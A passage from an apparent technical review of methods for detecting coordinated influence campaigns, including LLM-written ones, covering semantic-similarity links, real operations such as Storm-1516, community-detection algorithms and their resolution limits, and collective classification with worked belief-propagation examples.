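With one campaign post a day and a vague claim, the detector's ROC-AUC was still 0.94 for paraphrased posts and 0.87 for personas, but precision among the ten highest-scoring channels fell to 0.10 and 0.03. Across the three repetitions, the top-ten lists contained a total of three campaign channels for paraphrased posts and one for personas.

Most of this follows from how the score is calculated. In the previous section's example, the link between two busy campaign channels had a weight of 0.29, and five such links gave a score of 1.43. With one campaign post a day, the weight is 1/11, or 0.09, and the score is only 0.45. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also scored real channels over a week with no campaign in the data. The median was 0.14, but one channel in ten scored above 0.44.

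A quiet campaign channel therefore scores about as high as the most repetitive tenth of ordinary channels. Many of those ordinary channels are aggregators that relay reports from the same news agencies, or state-aligned outlets that repeat each other. With 195 ordinary channels, a ROC-AUC of 0.94 means about 12 of them rank above a campaign channel on average, which is enough to fill a top-ten list.

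Watching for longer doesn't solve this by itself, because the numbers of matches and posts grow together and their ratio stays the same. Discounting matches about the day's main news might help, just as the null model of Silva and colleagues discounts popular posts, but the experiment did not include such a correction.

Analysts also cannot rely on reading the posts. In a *PNAS* study of posts about the 2024 US presidential debate, 1,122 people identified the AI-written posts in 58.6% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing, according to SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026). They did worse with posts from X than with posts from TikTok, and tended to take a negative tone as a sign of a human author.

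### Whose channels the detector flags

An investigator can lower the threshold to catch quiet campaigns, but the detector may then flag many ordinary channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the threshold separately for each campaign so that the detector caught 80% of the campaign's channels, then counted the ordinary channels it flagged. For busy campaigns, the semantic detector flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels. For the quiet persona campaign, it flagged 16.6%, or about 32 of 195, to find eight of the ten campaign channels.

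Those errors were more common in some groups of channels than in others. The detector flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 29% of aggregators of open-source military intelligence and 27% of channels aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli channels.

The word-overlap detector was even more uneven, and in a different direction. During the war it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. Percentages for such small groups are rough, but the reversal suggests that the detectors flag whichever community repeats itself most, by the measure in use and in the weeks under study, and are not biased towards one side in general. An audit of one detector in a calm month would therefore be weak evidence about another detector, or about the same one in a war.

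### When the background is written by models too

*TeleTwin* gets its name from a second experiment, a simulated copy of part of Telegram. The same Qwen model played 100 channels, each set up from a real channel's description, sample posts and habits. Another 20 channels, run by states or their media, replayed their real messages. Over the first 24 days of June 2025, the simulation's daily number of posts about the wars in Gaza and Iran closely followed the real number, with a correlation of 0.93. But a simple classifier could easily separate the simulated posts from real ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.96.

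Antonakaki and Ioannidis then added campaign channels to the simulation, and every detector failed. Semantic similarity, which had perfectly separated the paraphrased campaign from real channels, scored 0.61 and 0.58 in two runs. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it also had to flag between 62 and 72 of the 120 ordinary ones.

The simulated channels all reacted to the same news in the style of the same model, so they kept publishing near-identical posts. Even without a campaign, their median semantic score was 6.1, about 40 times the real channels' 0.14. Scores can be this high because one post can match several others. The campaign channels also published more cover posts than in the first experiment, 45.5 a day instead of ten. By the same calculation as before, this lowers the campaign posts' contribution from 1.43 to about 0.40. But even 1.43 would add little to scores of around 6,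 so the uniform background was probably the main cause.

Anyone with only the simulated results would have concluded that semantic detection doesn't work. This matters because researchers often turn to simulation when they lack labelled data. In an earlier simulation of a botnet, BotSim (2024), detectors trained on older data lost accuracy. BotSim tested the detection of single accounts on a Twitter-like platform, so the failure in the Telegram simulation doesn't directly apply to it. But any simulated benchmark for semantic links should report how similar its ordinary accounts are to each other, alongside the same measurement on real data. Ordinary accounts that are too varied would cause the opposite error, making campaigns look easy to find.

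Antonakaki and Ioannidis also warn that if more ordinary people on real platforms write their posts with language models, those posts may become more alike, which would make campaigns stand out less. The 40-fold difference is not a forecast of this effect, though, because real users choose different models, give them different instructions and care about different things. The simulated channels shared one model and had no memory beyond their sample posts and the last six hours of their feeds.

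The simulation also suggests that a detector may flag people whom a campaign has persuaded. In some runs, ordinary channels could see the campaign's posts. In each of the two runs with a paraphrased campaign, 15 ordinary channels restated its claim in their own posts, and the semantic detector flagged 11 of them. It flagged about half of the other ordinary channels, so restating the claim seems to have raised the risk of being flagged, although the numbers are small. The detector can't separate the campaign from the people it has convinced, because both say the same thing. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest using account history and the direction of influence as additional evidence.

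### Adding up weak judgements about single posts

The classifier's success at recognising simulated posts suggests a different kind of link. A detector can estimate whether each post is machine-written and then look for places where such posts are concentrated, instead of comparing what two accounts say.

Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) found in *Lost in Transformation* that tracking the number of flagged posts on a topic over time can reveal a campaign even when the text classifier is unreliable, provided that a large amount of artificial content appears at the same time. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of human posts and 70% of machine-written ones, and a topic normally gets 1,000 human posts an hour. It would flag about 50 of them, typically varying by about seven from hour to hour. If a campaign adds 100 posts in one hour, the count rises to about 120, far outside the normal range. If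 a quieter campaign adds only ten, the count rises to about 57, which could easily be chance.

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) mixed GPT-written messages into real streams of posts and compared several text detectors. The best was RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that researchers often train as a classifier. Adding up its results by user, period and topic revealed clear patterns from the artificial campaigns. On real posts about the 2024 US presidential election, the same method showed a growing amount of AI-generated content and coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics.

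The election result is harder to interpret than the controlled one. More flagged posts could mean more campaigns or more ordinary people starting to write with ChatGPT, and adding up results by user does not separate the two. A burst of flagged posts on one topic is better evidence of a campaign, although a news event can also cause one.

The method is also affected by its text detector's errors, and adding up many results cancels only errors that are independent. If the detector tends to flag very short posts, like the one Yang and Menczer tried, someone who writes many of them would look more suspicious with each one. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, cited in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), reported in 2026 that newer detectors rarely flag human writing but sometimes miss AI text that imitates real authors.

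How well a text detector works depends heavily on whether its training examples resemble the campaign's posts. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) describes a RoBERTa detector trained on 8,000 election-related claims written by people and by three openly available models. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) reports a precision of 0.87 to 0.97 for its text detector. This was measured on validation data, with a threshold that favoured precision over recall. *When Detection Fails* (2025) considers an operator who adapts a model to the style of social media and keeps it private. The defender then has no samples from that model to train on, and text-level detection can fail.

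*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* first finds coordinated accounts by their behaviour and only then checks how much of their text is machine-written. This order is safer because an ordinary person who writes with a chatbot is not flagged for that alone.

### What real operators left behind

Some real campaigns contain more copied text than the invented ones did. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that belonged to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation. The sites imitated news outlets, and a language model apparently rewrote existing articles for them. Even with exact duplicates removed, nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in the ordinary French press. Text matching would therefore have linked some of these articles, even though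 a model apparently wrote them.

The operators had also published traces of their instructions on 50 of the 84 sites. One article included the model's ten-point checklist of what it had done, including condemning President Macron and presenting Vladimir Putin positively. 81 articles, most of them on a single site, used a persona, often an expert with over 30 years of experience. Fox8's refusal messages were the same kind of accident. Such traces can link sites or accounts that share no sentences, but they depend on carelessness, so their absence doesn't show that sites or accounts are unconnected.

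A case on X looks more like the paraphrased campaigns. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025), a report by a company that sells detection software, describes at least 400 accounts that mostly praised officials of the second Trump administration. The accounts posted only replies, usually 5 to 15 minutes after the original post, without web links or images. The wording varied, but replies about the same person repeated the same adjectives. They repeatedly called the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, "honest" and "transparent". Alethea says these variations made the wider network harder to detect than one that posts identical text.

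Alethea reported that other similarities still exposed the network. Most of the accounts were created in batches on a few days, with no news event to explain the timing. Some shared a profile picture. Almost all activity fell on weekdays between about 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Eastern time. One account also posted an error message that Alethea could reproduce word for word with Google's Gemini.

The network averaged 390 posts a day, or about one per account, the rate at which semantic detection stopped working in the Telegram experiment. The comparison is loose because these accounts published no cover posts, so a larger share of their output could match. The accounts' opinions were less consistent than their habits. After the Justice Department declined to release an Epstein "client list" in July 2025, some accounts defended the decision and others attacked it. One account both praised and condemned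 the television host Rachel Maddow. Linking accounts by opinion would therefore have split this network, which links based on creation dates would have kept together.

Alethea did not identify the network's operator, and nobody has published a list of the network's true members, so Alethea's recall is unknown. Accounts with varied creation dates and their own pictures could have belonged to the same network and gone unnoticed. Posting during office hours is weak evidence, since many real people post from work.

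Rewording posts doesn't change which accounts are followed or which posts are reposted, so follows and reposts should work as well for detection as before wherever a person or a script still chooses them. None of these studies tested what happens when a model makes those choices too. The table shows what remains of each link.

| Link | What weakens it | What remains usable |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | Paraphrase and translation | Recycled sentences and leaked instructions, as in Storm-1516 |
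| Same URL | Posts without web links | Campaigns that promote a website, even with varied wording |
| Same timing | Posts spread over hours | Shared working hours and reply delays, as supporting evidence |
| Word overlap | Vague claims, small campaigns, busy news periods | Rare names that a paraphrase has to keep |
| Similar meaning | Few campaign posts, a uniform background, contradictory opinions | Busy campaigns, including those in several languages |
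| Machine-written posts on the same topic | Ordinary use of chatbots, very short posts, private models | Large bursts that stand out from the topic's normal level |
| Creation date or profile picture | Accounts of mixed age with separate pictures | Batches of accounts with no event to explain them |
| Same repost, or a follow | Agents that vary their own actions (untested here) | Campaigns in which a script or a person chooses the actions |

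## Finding coordinated groups by clustering

After choosing and weighting the links, an investigator has a network but still has to identify the suspicious accounts in it. If none of the accounts are labelled, the investigator can only use the pattern of links to work out which ones belong together.

### Keeping only the strongest links

The simplest method deletes every link below a cut-off and treats each set of accounts that remains connected as a group. Such a group is called a connected component, meaning that a chain of links joins every member to every other and no link leads outside the group. In the eight-account network from the first section, all the accounts form one component because H has one link to A–D and one to E–G. If both of H's links fall below the cut-off, A–D and E–G become separate components and H is left alone.

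In *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), researchers compared 49,333 accounts by their reposts, hashtags, web links, vocabulary and images, and kept only the strongest 0.001% of links between accounts. This left 11 components containing 542 accounts in total, or 1.1% of those compared, few enough to examine by hand. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) describes an equally cautious search of the US election debate on X, which identified 34 accounts. By late October 2024, X had suspended eight of them and restricted two.

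Connected components are quick to compute and easy to explain to people who must act on the result. But a single strong link can merge two unrelated groups, and a strict cut-off removes many campaign accounts. Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior*, filtered data on a Russian campaign with 3,293 labelled accounts. In the network of shared URLs, their filter removed 90% of the ordinary accounts, but also 77% of the campaign accounts.

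### Modularity and the Louvain algorithm

Filtering often leaves one large component that still needs dividing. The usual guide is modularity, which compares the links inside each group with the number that chance would put there:

Q = Σ [ l(s) / L − (d(s) / 2L)² ]

The sum runs over the groups s. L is the number of links in the network, l(s) is the number inside group s, and d(s) is the number of link ends that belong to members of the group. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second is the share expected if links joined accounts at random, with each account keeping the same number of links.

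The eight-account network has ten links. If H joins its friends E, F and G, their group has 4 internal links and 9 link ends, and the other group has 5 and 11. Modularity is then 0.5 − 0.55² + 0.4 − 0.45², or 0.395. It would be 0.355 with H in the other group and 0.365 with H alone, so H belongs with the friends by a small margin.

Nobody can try every possible division of a large network. The Louvain algorithm searches for a good one in steps:

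1. Put every account in a group of its own.
2. Move each account to the neighbouring group that raises modularity most, and repeat until no move helps.
3. Treat each group as a single account that has all its members' links, and return to step 2.
4. Stop when modularity no longer rises.

Louvain is fast, doesn't need the number of groups in advance, and can separate groups that a few strong links connect. However, it assigns every account to a group.

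High modularity is also not evidence of a campaign. Yi (2025), in *Unveiling Behavioral Differences in Bilingual Information Operations*, ran Louvain on English and Spanish tweets about the 2024 US election. Modularity ranged from 0.375 for Spanish-language accounts that shared web domains to 0.904 for those that shared hashtags. Yi had no labels to check the clusters against, and people who follow different topics would also use different hashtags. Fortunato and Barthélemy point out in *Resolution limit in community detection* that even random networks can reach very high modularity.

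### How small groups disappear into large ones

Modularity has a more serious problem for anyone looking for small campaigns. Merging two groups gains the links between them, l(1,2), and adds to the number expected by chance. Working through the formula, modularity rises if

l(1,2) > d(1) × d(2) / 2L

As the network grows, L grows and the right-hand side shrinks. In a large enough network, even a single link between two small groups is more than expected by chance, so the algorithm merges the two groups.

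Fortunato and Barthélemy derived the sizes at which this happens. In a network with L links, two equal groups with one link between them, and one link each to the rest of the network, merge if each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal links. For a network of one million links, this threshold is 707. Any community the algorithm reports with fewer than √(2L) internal links, or 1,414 in this example, may therefore be two or more tightly linked groups merged together. Larger communities can also hide smaller ones if the smaller ones have more links to each other.

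A group of 50 accounts that are all linked to each other has 1,225 internal links. This is above 707, so two such groups joined by a single link stay separate. But each group has 2,450 internal link ends, and 2,450² ÷ 2,000,000 is only about 3. If the groups have no other outside links, four of the 2,500 possible links between them are enough to merge them.

A campaign is more likely to be absorbed by a large community of ordinary accounts. Suppose that community holds a tenth of all the link ends in the network. By the inequality, it absorbs the campaign once more than a tenth of the campaign's link ends lead to it. Each of the 50 accounts has 49 links to the others. If each also has five links into the community, the share is 5 of 54, or 9.3%, and the campaign stays separate. A sixth link per account raises the share to 6 of 55, or 10.9%, and the campaign is absorbed. An account could easily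 pick up six such links by reposting popular posts as cover.

The problem affects real networks. A published analysis divided Amazon's product recommendation network, which has about 2.5 million links, into 1,684 communities. Fortunato and Barthélemy estimated that more than 95% of these were below the √(2L) threshold. *Community detection in graphs* (2009), a review of the field, warns that many small communities may go undetected because real networks usually contain communities of very different sizes.

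Results on social media data are less clear. Mannocci and colleagues built a network of 7.3 million links from tweets about the 2019 British election. At that size the threshold is about 3,800 links, as many as in a fully linked group of 87 accounts. Louvain found 175 communities and Infomap found 366. Infomap groups accounts so that a random walker following the links would tend to stay within a group. On the Russian campaign's much smaller network, which was already in 762 separate pieces, Louvain found 785 communities and Infomap found 761. The researchers suspect that Louvain merged loosely connected parts of the British network. When they used only shared reposts, Infomap found fewer communities than Louvain, 65 against 100.

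### Looking for smaller groups

One remedy is to multiply the chance term by a resolution parameter γ. With γ = 10, the two groups of 50 would merge only if they had at least 31 links between them, instead of four. But a high γ also breaks up large groups. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, showed that when group sizes vary widely, no value of γ prevents both the merging of small groups and the splitting of large ones, even if other methods find the groups easily. An investigator may not mind if the algorithm splits a large fan community, but it could also split a large campaign. Running the algorithm with several values of γ can help by showing which groups persist.

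The Constant Potts Model compares the density of links between groups with a fixed value, which the investigator has to choose, instead of with what chance would produce. Two groups merge only if the share of possible links between them that exist exceeds this value. If the value is 0.1, two groups of 50 need more than 250 links between them to merge, however large the rest of the network is. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) cites a proof that the model has no resolution limit under one formal definition, but adds that this definition doesn't cover the whole problem.

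Another option is to run the algorithm again inside each community. Fortunato and Barthélemy did this for a social network of 67 people and went from 10 groups to 21. They recommend it as a check but don't consider it entirely safe, because it ignores links that cross the original boundaries. Filtering links before clustering also helps. If only 10,000 of the million links remain, the √(2L) threshold falls from 1,414 to 141 links, about the number in a fully linked group of 17 accounts.

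Weber and Neumann combine Louvain with a local search to find what they call highly coordinating communities. Within each Louvain community, their algorithm starts from the heaviest link and repeatedly adds the heaviest remaining link that touches the group. It stops when a new link would lower the group's average weight below the average of the whole network, or below a fraction θ of the group's previous average. Suppose θ is 0.9 and the candidate links have weights of 20, 18, 16 and 4. The average goes from 20 to 19 to 18, staying above 0.9 times the previous average each time. The fourth link would lower it to 14.5, which is less than 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, so the group ends with three links.

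Unlike Louvain alone, this method leaves most accounts out of any group. It also uses the positions of strong links, which a plain cut-off ignores, so two heavy links in different parts of a community don't end up in the same group. Weber and Neumann also chose it for speed, with live streams of posts in mind. However, θ needs tuning, and the algorithm grows only one group per Louvain community. If Louvain has merged two campaigns, the search may return only the one with the heaviest link. The method is also better suited to accounts that coordinate repeatedly than to, say, 100 accounts that an operator pays to repost a single post.

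### Pruning accounts instead of links

Edge filtering, the deletion of weak links, keeps an account if it closely resembles at least one other. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri and colleagues proposed node pruning, which keeps an account if it resembles many others that are themselves well connected. The measure is eigenvector centrality:

x(a) = (1/λ) Σ x(b)

The sum runs over the neighbours b of account a, and λ is a constant (the largest eigenvalue of the table of links) that makes all the equations hold at once. An account therefore scores highly if its neighbours do.

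In the eight-account network, B and C have the highest score, which can be set to 1. A then scores 0.92, D 0.75, H 0.46, F 0.31, and E and G 0.19 each. D and E both have two links, but D scores higher because its neighbours belong to the denser group. A cut-off at 0.5 would keep only A, B, C and D, so it would miss E, F and G if they were a second, smaller campaign.

Luceri and colleagues tested edge filtering and node pruning on Twitter takedown data from campaigns in China, Cuba, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates (counted as one), Iran, Russia and Venezuela, along with ordinary accounts that had used the same hashtags at the same time. With cut-offs from earlier studies, edge filtering had an average ROC-AUC between 0.47 and 0.61, depending on the type of link. Using the labels to find the best cut-offs raised the range to between 0.52 and 0.72. Node pruning improved precision by 0.42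 on average over edge filtering, with similar recall. They tuned both methods for this comparison, so an investigator without labels should expect worse results.

The accounts' activity may also explain some of the improvement. The Chinese campaign accounts in the data had about 2,700 tweets each, while the ordinary accounts had about 46, because the dataset included at most 100 from each ordinary account. Very active accounts overlap with many others by chance, which would make them central.

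Silva and colleagues, whose null model corrects for activity, also tried ranking accounts by eigenvector centrality. The ROC-AUC was 0.98 on a Cuban campaign but 0.22 on an Iranian one, where ordinary accounts were more central than the campaign's accounts. The average over nine campaigns was about 0.7, slightly worse than counting each account's remaining links. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier test, which used different campaigns and link types, but they show that centrality is not a reliable sign in every campaign.

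### Merging several kinds of link

Campaigns differ in what their accounts have in common. The table gives the share of each campaign's accounts that the networks in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* captured. The last column is for a fused network, which links two accounts if any of the five separate networks links them.

| Campaign | Same URLs | Same reposts | Similar text | Same hashtag sequence | Fast reposts | Fused |
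|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | 44% | 94% | 73% | 82% | 71% | 97% |
| Russia | 94% | 59% | 90% | 60% | 34% | 97% |
| Egypt and UAE | 89% | 76% | 81% | 70% | 11% | 96% |
| Venezuela | 91% | 85% | 77% | 38% | 61% | 96% |
| Iran | 61% | 62% | 64% | 25% | 22% | 87% |
| China | 77% | 58% | 32% | 17% | 12% | 84% |

Node pruning on the fused network had an average ROC-AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.76. Fusion made accuracy more even across campaigns, though it didn't improve the result for every one. Even accuracy is useful because an investigator rarely knows in advance which kind of link a new campaign will leave. Using the weights of the fused links didn't help, and neither did combining node pruning with edge filtering.

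Iannucci and colleagues warn that merging networks can also hide real coordination of one kind among a large number of meaningless coincidences of another. The strictest alternative is to keep only pairs of accounts that are linked in every way, but this leaves very few accounts. When Mannocci and colleagues required all five of their link types, the British network shrank from 39,646 accounts to 257, and the Russian one from 6,921 to 6.

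Multilayer clustering avoids both extremes. It keeps each type of link in its own layer and ties each account weakly to its own copies in the other layers. A multilayer version of Louvain can find groups that span several layers or only one. It compares the links in each layer with what chance would produce in that layer, so a small group of accounts that share URLs isn't measured against millions of hashtag links. Mannocci and colleagues found that this preserved nearly all the communities visible in single layers and revealed others, whereas merging the layers first lost many, though finding more communities doesn't necessarily mean finding more campaigns.

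### On TikTok and across platforms

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* applies node pruning to 1.35 million videos that 362,000 users posted about the US election between August and October 2024. Reposts are rare on TikTok, so the researchers linked accounts by hashtag sequences, web domains, posting times, speech and images. They transcribed the speech automatically and counted a match only if two accounts posted identical speech in the same second at least twice. For hashtags and domains, they kept the most central 2% of accounts. For posting times, they deleted all but the strongest 0.5% of links, then kept the most central 5% of accounts.

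The hashtag network for August produced 68 accounts, all linked to each other. Their usernames began with the same presidential candidate's name, their videos had the same watermark, and more than a third of the videos used AI-generated voices. The clustering used none of these features, so they are independent evidence of coordination. September's hashtag network produced another 68 accounts, none of them in the first group. That month the researchers also found 42 accounts that posted identical audio over different pictures. Much of the audio was apparently a synthetic imitation of the candidate's voice. A detector that compared only the images would probably have missed these accounts.

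Different types of link mostly exposed different accounts, even within what looked like one campaign. In August, for example, accounts promoting a second candidate appeared in clusters of 16 accounts when linked by domain, 102 by speech and 67 by video, with little overlap. Duets and stitches, TikTok's formats for adding to someone else's video, revealed no suspicious groups, and video replies produced a cluster of people who were probably just arguing about politics. Posting times revealed a coordinated group that sold merchandise for both parties and another that promoted stock-market videos, but neither was an obvious attempt to influence the election.

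The study has no labels, so its precision and recall are unknown. Its cut-offs are also relative, so they would select the most central 2% of accounts even in a network with no campaign. The manual checks were therefore essential.

A search can also cover several platforms at once if it uses links that work on all of them, such as URLs. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* covers election posts from May and June 2024 and combines edge filtering with node pruning. To choose the two cut-offs without labels, the researchers raised them step by step, looking for the point at which even the least dense remaining component became tightly connected. A component's density is the share of its possible links that exist. For links based on similar text, they used fixed cut-offs and searched each platform separately.

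The URL and text searches together flagged 764 accounts on X (0.43% of those in the data), 233 Telegram channels (1.49%) and 25 Facebook accounts (0.41%). Most links between platforms joined X accounts to Telegram channels. The two searches had almost no accounts in common, with an overlap of 1.3% on Telegram, 0.5% on X and none on Facebook. All 16 Facebook accounts that the text search flagged belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning media network. This method can't easily distinguish a publisher that posts the same story on all its pages from a campaign.

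### Clustering inside the platforms

Platforms have used clustering for more than a decade. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes Facebook's SynchroTrap, which grouped accounts that repeatedly took the same actions at around the same time. It was built to find malicious accounts in general, well before language models could write convincing posts.

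*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system used against AI-generated spam on a "major Online Video Platform", presumably YouTube. Spammers there use generative AI to produce unique, localised versions of the same material, which defeats moderation based only on content. The system therefore clusters accounts by how closely they are related, then uses a classifier to find clusters in which synthetic spam is common. Fine-tuned language models help it recognise new spam trends.

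In six months the platform removed 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels, and the language models halved the number of human reviews. The system targeted synthetic spam, so these figures don't show how well it would find a political influence campaign that posts plausible opinions. The number of removals doesn't measure precision either. The clusters averaged only 2.6 channels, far smaller than the groups that modularity can reliably separate in a large network. A platform that looked only for large communities would probably have missed most of them.

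## Labelling linked accounts jointly

Unlike clustering, collective classification uses what an investigator already knows about particular accounts. A platform may have traced some accounts to an operator and verified the owners of others, and collective classification uses these findings as its seed labels.

Each account's label depends on its neighbours' labels, so the algorithm has to work out all the labels together. It can't compare every combination, because even 300 unlabelled accounts with two possible labels each have 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. *Collective Classification in Network Data* (Sen, Namata and colleagues, 2008) introduces and compares four widely used algorithms for the task.

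Macskassy and Provost (2007), in *Classification in Networked Data*, divide methods for labelling linked accounts jointly into three parts. A local classifier makes a first estimate from an account's own features, a relational classifier makes an estimate from the account's neighbours, and a collective inference procedure repeatedly updates the estimates across the network. In their tests, which used only labels and links, the simplest method did very well. They also found that the best technique depends on whether few or many labels are known at the start, and that choosing which links to use matters much as choosing features does for an ordinary classifier.

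### Iterative classification and Gibbs sampling

Iterative classification is the easiest procedure to follow. Neville and Jensen had described it by 2000, and Fan and Huang (2017), in *Recurrent Collective Classification*, set it out in these steps:

1. Give every account a starting label or probability.
2. Summarise the current labels of each account's neighbours, for example as the share labelled campaign.
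3. Run a classifier on each account's own features together with this summary, and update all the labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing or a set number of rounds has passed.

Step 3 can use any standard classifier. During training, the classifier learns how much weight to give the neighbours' labels, and whether a campaign neighbour makes an account more or less suspicious.

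Gibbs sampling is a randomised version of iterative classification. Suppose an account currently has a 60% probability of belonging to the campaign. Iterative classification with firm labels would mark it as a campaign account in every round, and its neighbours' scores would rise as if that label were certain. Gibbs sampling draws the label at random using the 60% probability, so it marks the account as a campaign account in about six rounds out of ten. After many rounds, each account's estimated probability is the share of rounds in which it was marked as a campaign account. This takes longer, but the estimate for each account reflects the uncertainty about its neighbours' labels.

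### Belief propagation

Loopy belief propagation uses probabilities from the start. It needs a coupling matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of classes is associated across a link. If there are two classes and linked accounts tend to share a class (homophily), the matrix might give a probability of 0.9 that two linked accounts have the same class and 0.1 that they differ.

The matrix can also describe more complex patterns. *Linearized and Single-Pass Belief Propagation* (Gatterbauer, Günnemann and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from online auctions, where fraudsters rely on accomplices who build a good reputation by trading with honest people. Each row of the matrix shows the likely class of a neighbour.

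| | Honest | Accomplice | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Accomplice | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Fraudster | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Honest people mostly deal with other honest people. Accomplices never deal with each other, so a link to a known accomplice is evidence that someone is a fraudster rather than another accomplice. A similar matrix could describe campaign accounts that mostly link to ordinary ones, if the investigator knows the pattern in advance.

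The algorithm calculates a "message" for each direction of each link, which is a set of numbers with no connection to the posts that accounts send. The message from account u to account v gives the weight of u's evidence for each class x that v might have:

m(u→v, x) = Σ H(y, x) e(u, y) Π m(k→u, y)

The sum runs over the classes y that u might have, and the product runs over all of u's neighbours k except v. H is the coupling matrix, and e(u, y) is the prior probability that u belongs to class y, from a seed label or other evidence. The final probability that v belongs to class x is proportional to its own prior multiplied by all the incoming messages:

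b(v, x) ∝ e(v, x) Π m(u→v, x)

With the 0.9 coupling, an unlabelled account whose only neighbour is a known campaign account has a 0.9 probability of being a campaign account too. With two such neighbours, the probability is 0.9² ÷ (0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.99. One campaign neighbour and one ordinary neighbour cancel out, so the probability is 0.5. An account two links away from a single known campaign account has a probability of 0.82, because the class must either stay the same across both links (0.81) or change twice (0.01).

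These probabilities are exact if the network has no loops, but social networks have many. In a triangle of accounts, evidence about the first reaches the second, then the third, and then returns to the first as if it were new, so the probabilities may never converge. Judea Pearl, who invented belief propagation, warned against using it carelessly on networks with loops, though it has often given accurate results on them.

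### A linear version, worked through

Gatterbauer and colleagues replaced the multiplication with addition. On one network their version took 4 seconds instead of 40 minutes, and more than 99.9% of the labels agreed with those of standard belief propagation. With two classes, each account has a score equal to its probability of being a campaign account minus 0.5. A certain campaign account therefore starts at +0.5, a certain ordinary account at −0.5, and an unknown one at 0. In its simplest form, the method solves

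p = q + wAp

Here q holds the seed scores and p the final scores. A is the table of links, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and w is the strength of a link. An account's final score is its seed score plus w times the sum of its neighbours' final scores. If c is the probability that linked accounts have the same class, then w = 2c − 1. This follows from a derivation in *Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2018).

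In a network of five accounts, accounts 1, 2 and 3 all link to each other, 3 also links to 4, and 4 links to 5. Account 1 is known to be a campaign account, and account 5 is known to be ordinary. With w set to 0.2, linked accounts have the same class with probability 0.6. The calculation starts with p equal to q and applies the formula repeatedly. The last column is for a check described below.

| Account | Seed score | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final score | Final score with link 3–5 instead of 1–3 |
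|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.500 | +0.540 | +0.551 | +0.516 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.100 | +0.120 | +0.135 | +0.079 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.100 | +0.100 | +0.121 | −0.121 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.100 | −0.080 | −0.079 | −0.135 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.500 | −0.520 | −0.516 | −0.551 |

If a positive score is enough to flag an account, the method flags accounts 2 and 3 and leaves account 4 alone.

Counting routes through the network explains the scores. A direct link from a seed contributes 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10, and a route of two links contributes 0.5 × 0.2², or 0.02. Account 3 gains 0.10 from its direct link to the campaign seed and 0.02 from a second route to that seed through account 2, and it loses 0.02 from a two-link route to the ordinary seed. These sum to 0.10, and longer routes add another 0.02, which brings the score to 0.12.

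Some of those longer routes lead back to the account where they started. Account 1's score rises from +0.500 to +0.551 because accounts 2 and 3 return some of the suspicion they received from it. A fuller version of the formula subtracts most of this returned suspicion. A score of +0.551 corresponds to a probability of 1.05, which is impossible, so the scores are useful for ranking accounts but are not true probabilities.

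The calculation converges only if w times the largest eigenvalue of A is below 1. This eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which the number of routes grows with each extra step. If the number of routes grows faster than w shrinks their contributions, the scores grow without limit. Here the eigenvalue is 2.214, so the product is 0.44, and any w below 0.45 would work. A coupling of 0.9 corresponds to w = 0.8, which is too large even for this small network.

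### What one link can change

Suppose account 3 links to the ordinary seed, account 5, instead of the campaign seed, account 1. Account 3's score changes from +0.121 to −0.121, and the method no longer flags it. The two scores are equal in size because the new network is the mirror image of the old one, with account 3 in the middle. Account 2's score falls from +0.135 to +0.079 but stays above zero. The scores of the two seeds hardly change.

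Account 3 itself has not changed. When an unlabelled account has a score near zero, its label may depend on a single link, which may in turn depend on the cut-off or time window the investigator chose. A sensible check is to repeat the labelling with several windows and cut-offs, and to treat any account whose score changes sign as undecided. The investigator can also label only accounts whose scores are far enough from zero. With a threshold of 0.2, none of the three unlabelled accounts would get a label, which seems right with only two seeds and five links as evidence.

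### Tracing fake accounts from known ones

Joint labelling has long been used to detect Sybils, which are fake accounts controlled by one attacker. The attacker can link Sybils to each other at will, but a real person must accept any link to a real account. The main methods therefore assume that these links to real accounts, called attack edges, are scarce.

SybilRank, from 2012, starts with a set of known real accounts and spreads trust from them along the links. At each step it divides each account's trust among its neighbours. It stops after about log n steps, where n is the number of accounts, before much trust has crossed the few links to the fakes. It then divides each account's trust by its number of links and ranks the accounts by the result. SybilRank found many fake accounts on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network. On the Chinese network Renren, however, fake accounts had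 plenty of links to real ones, and methods of this kind did poorly.

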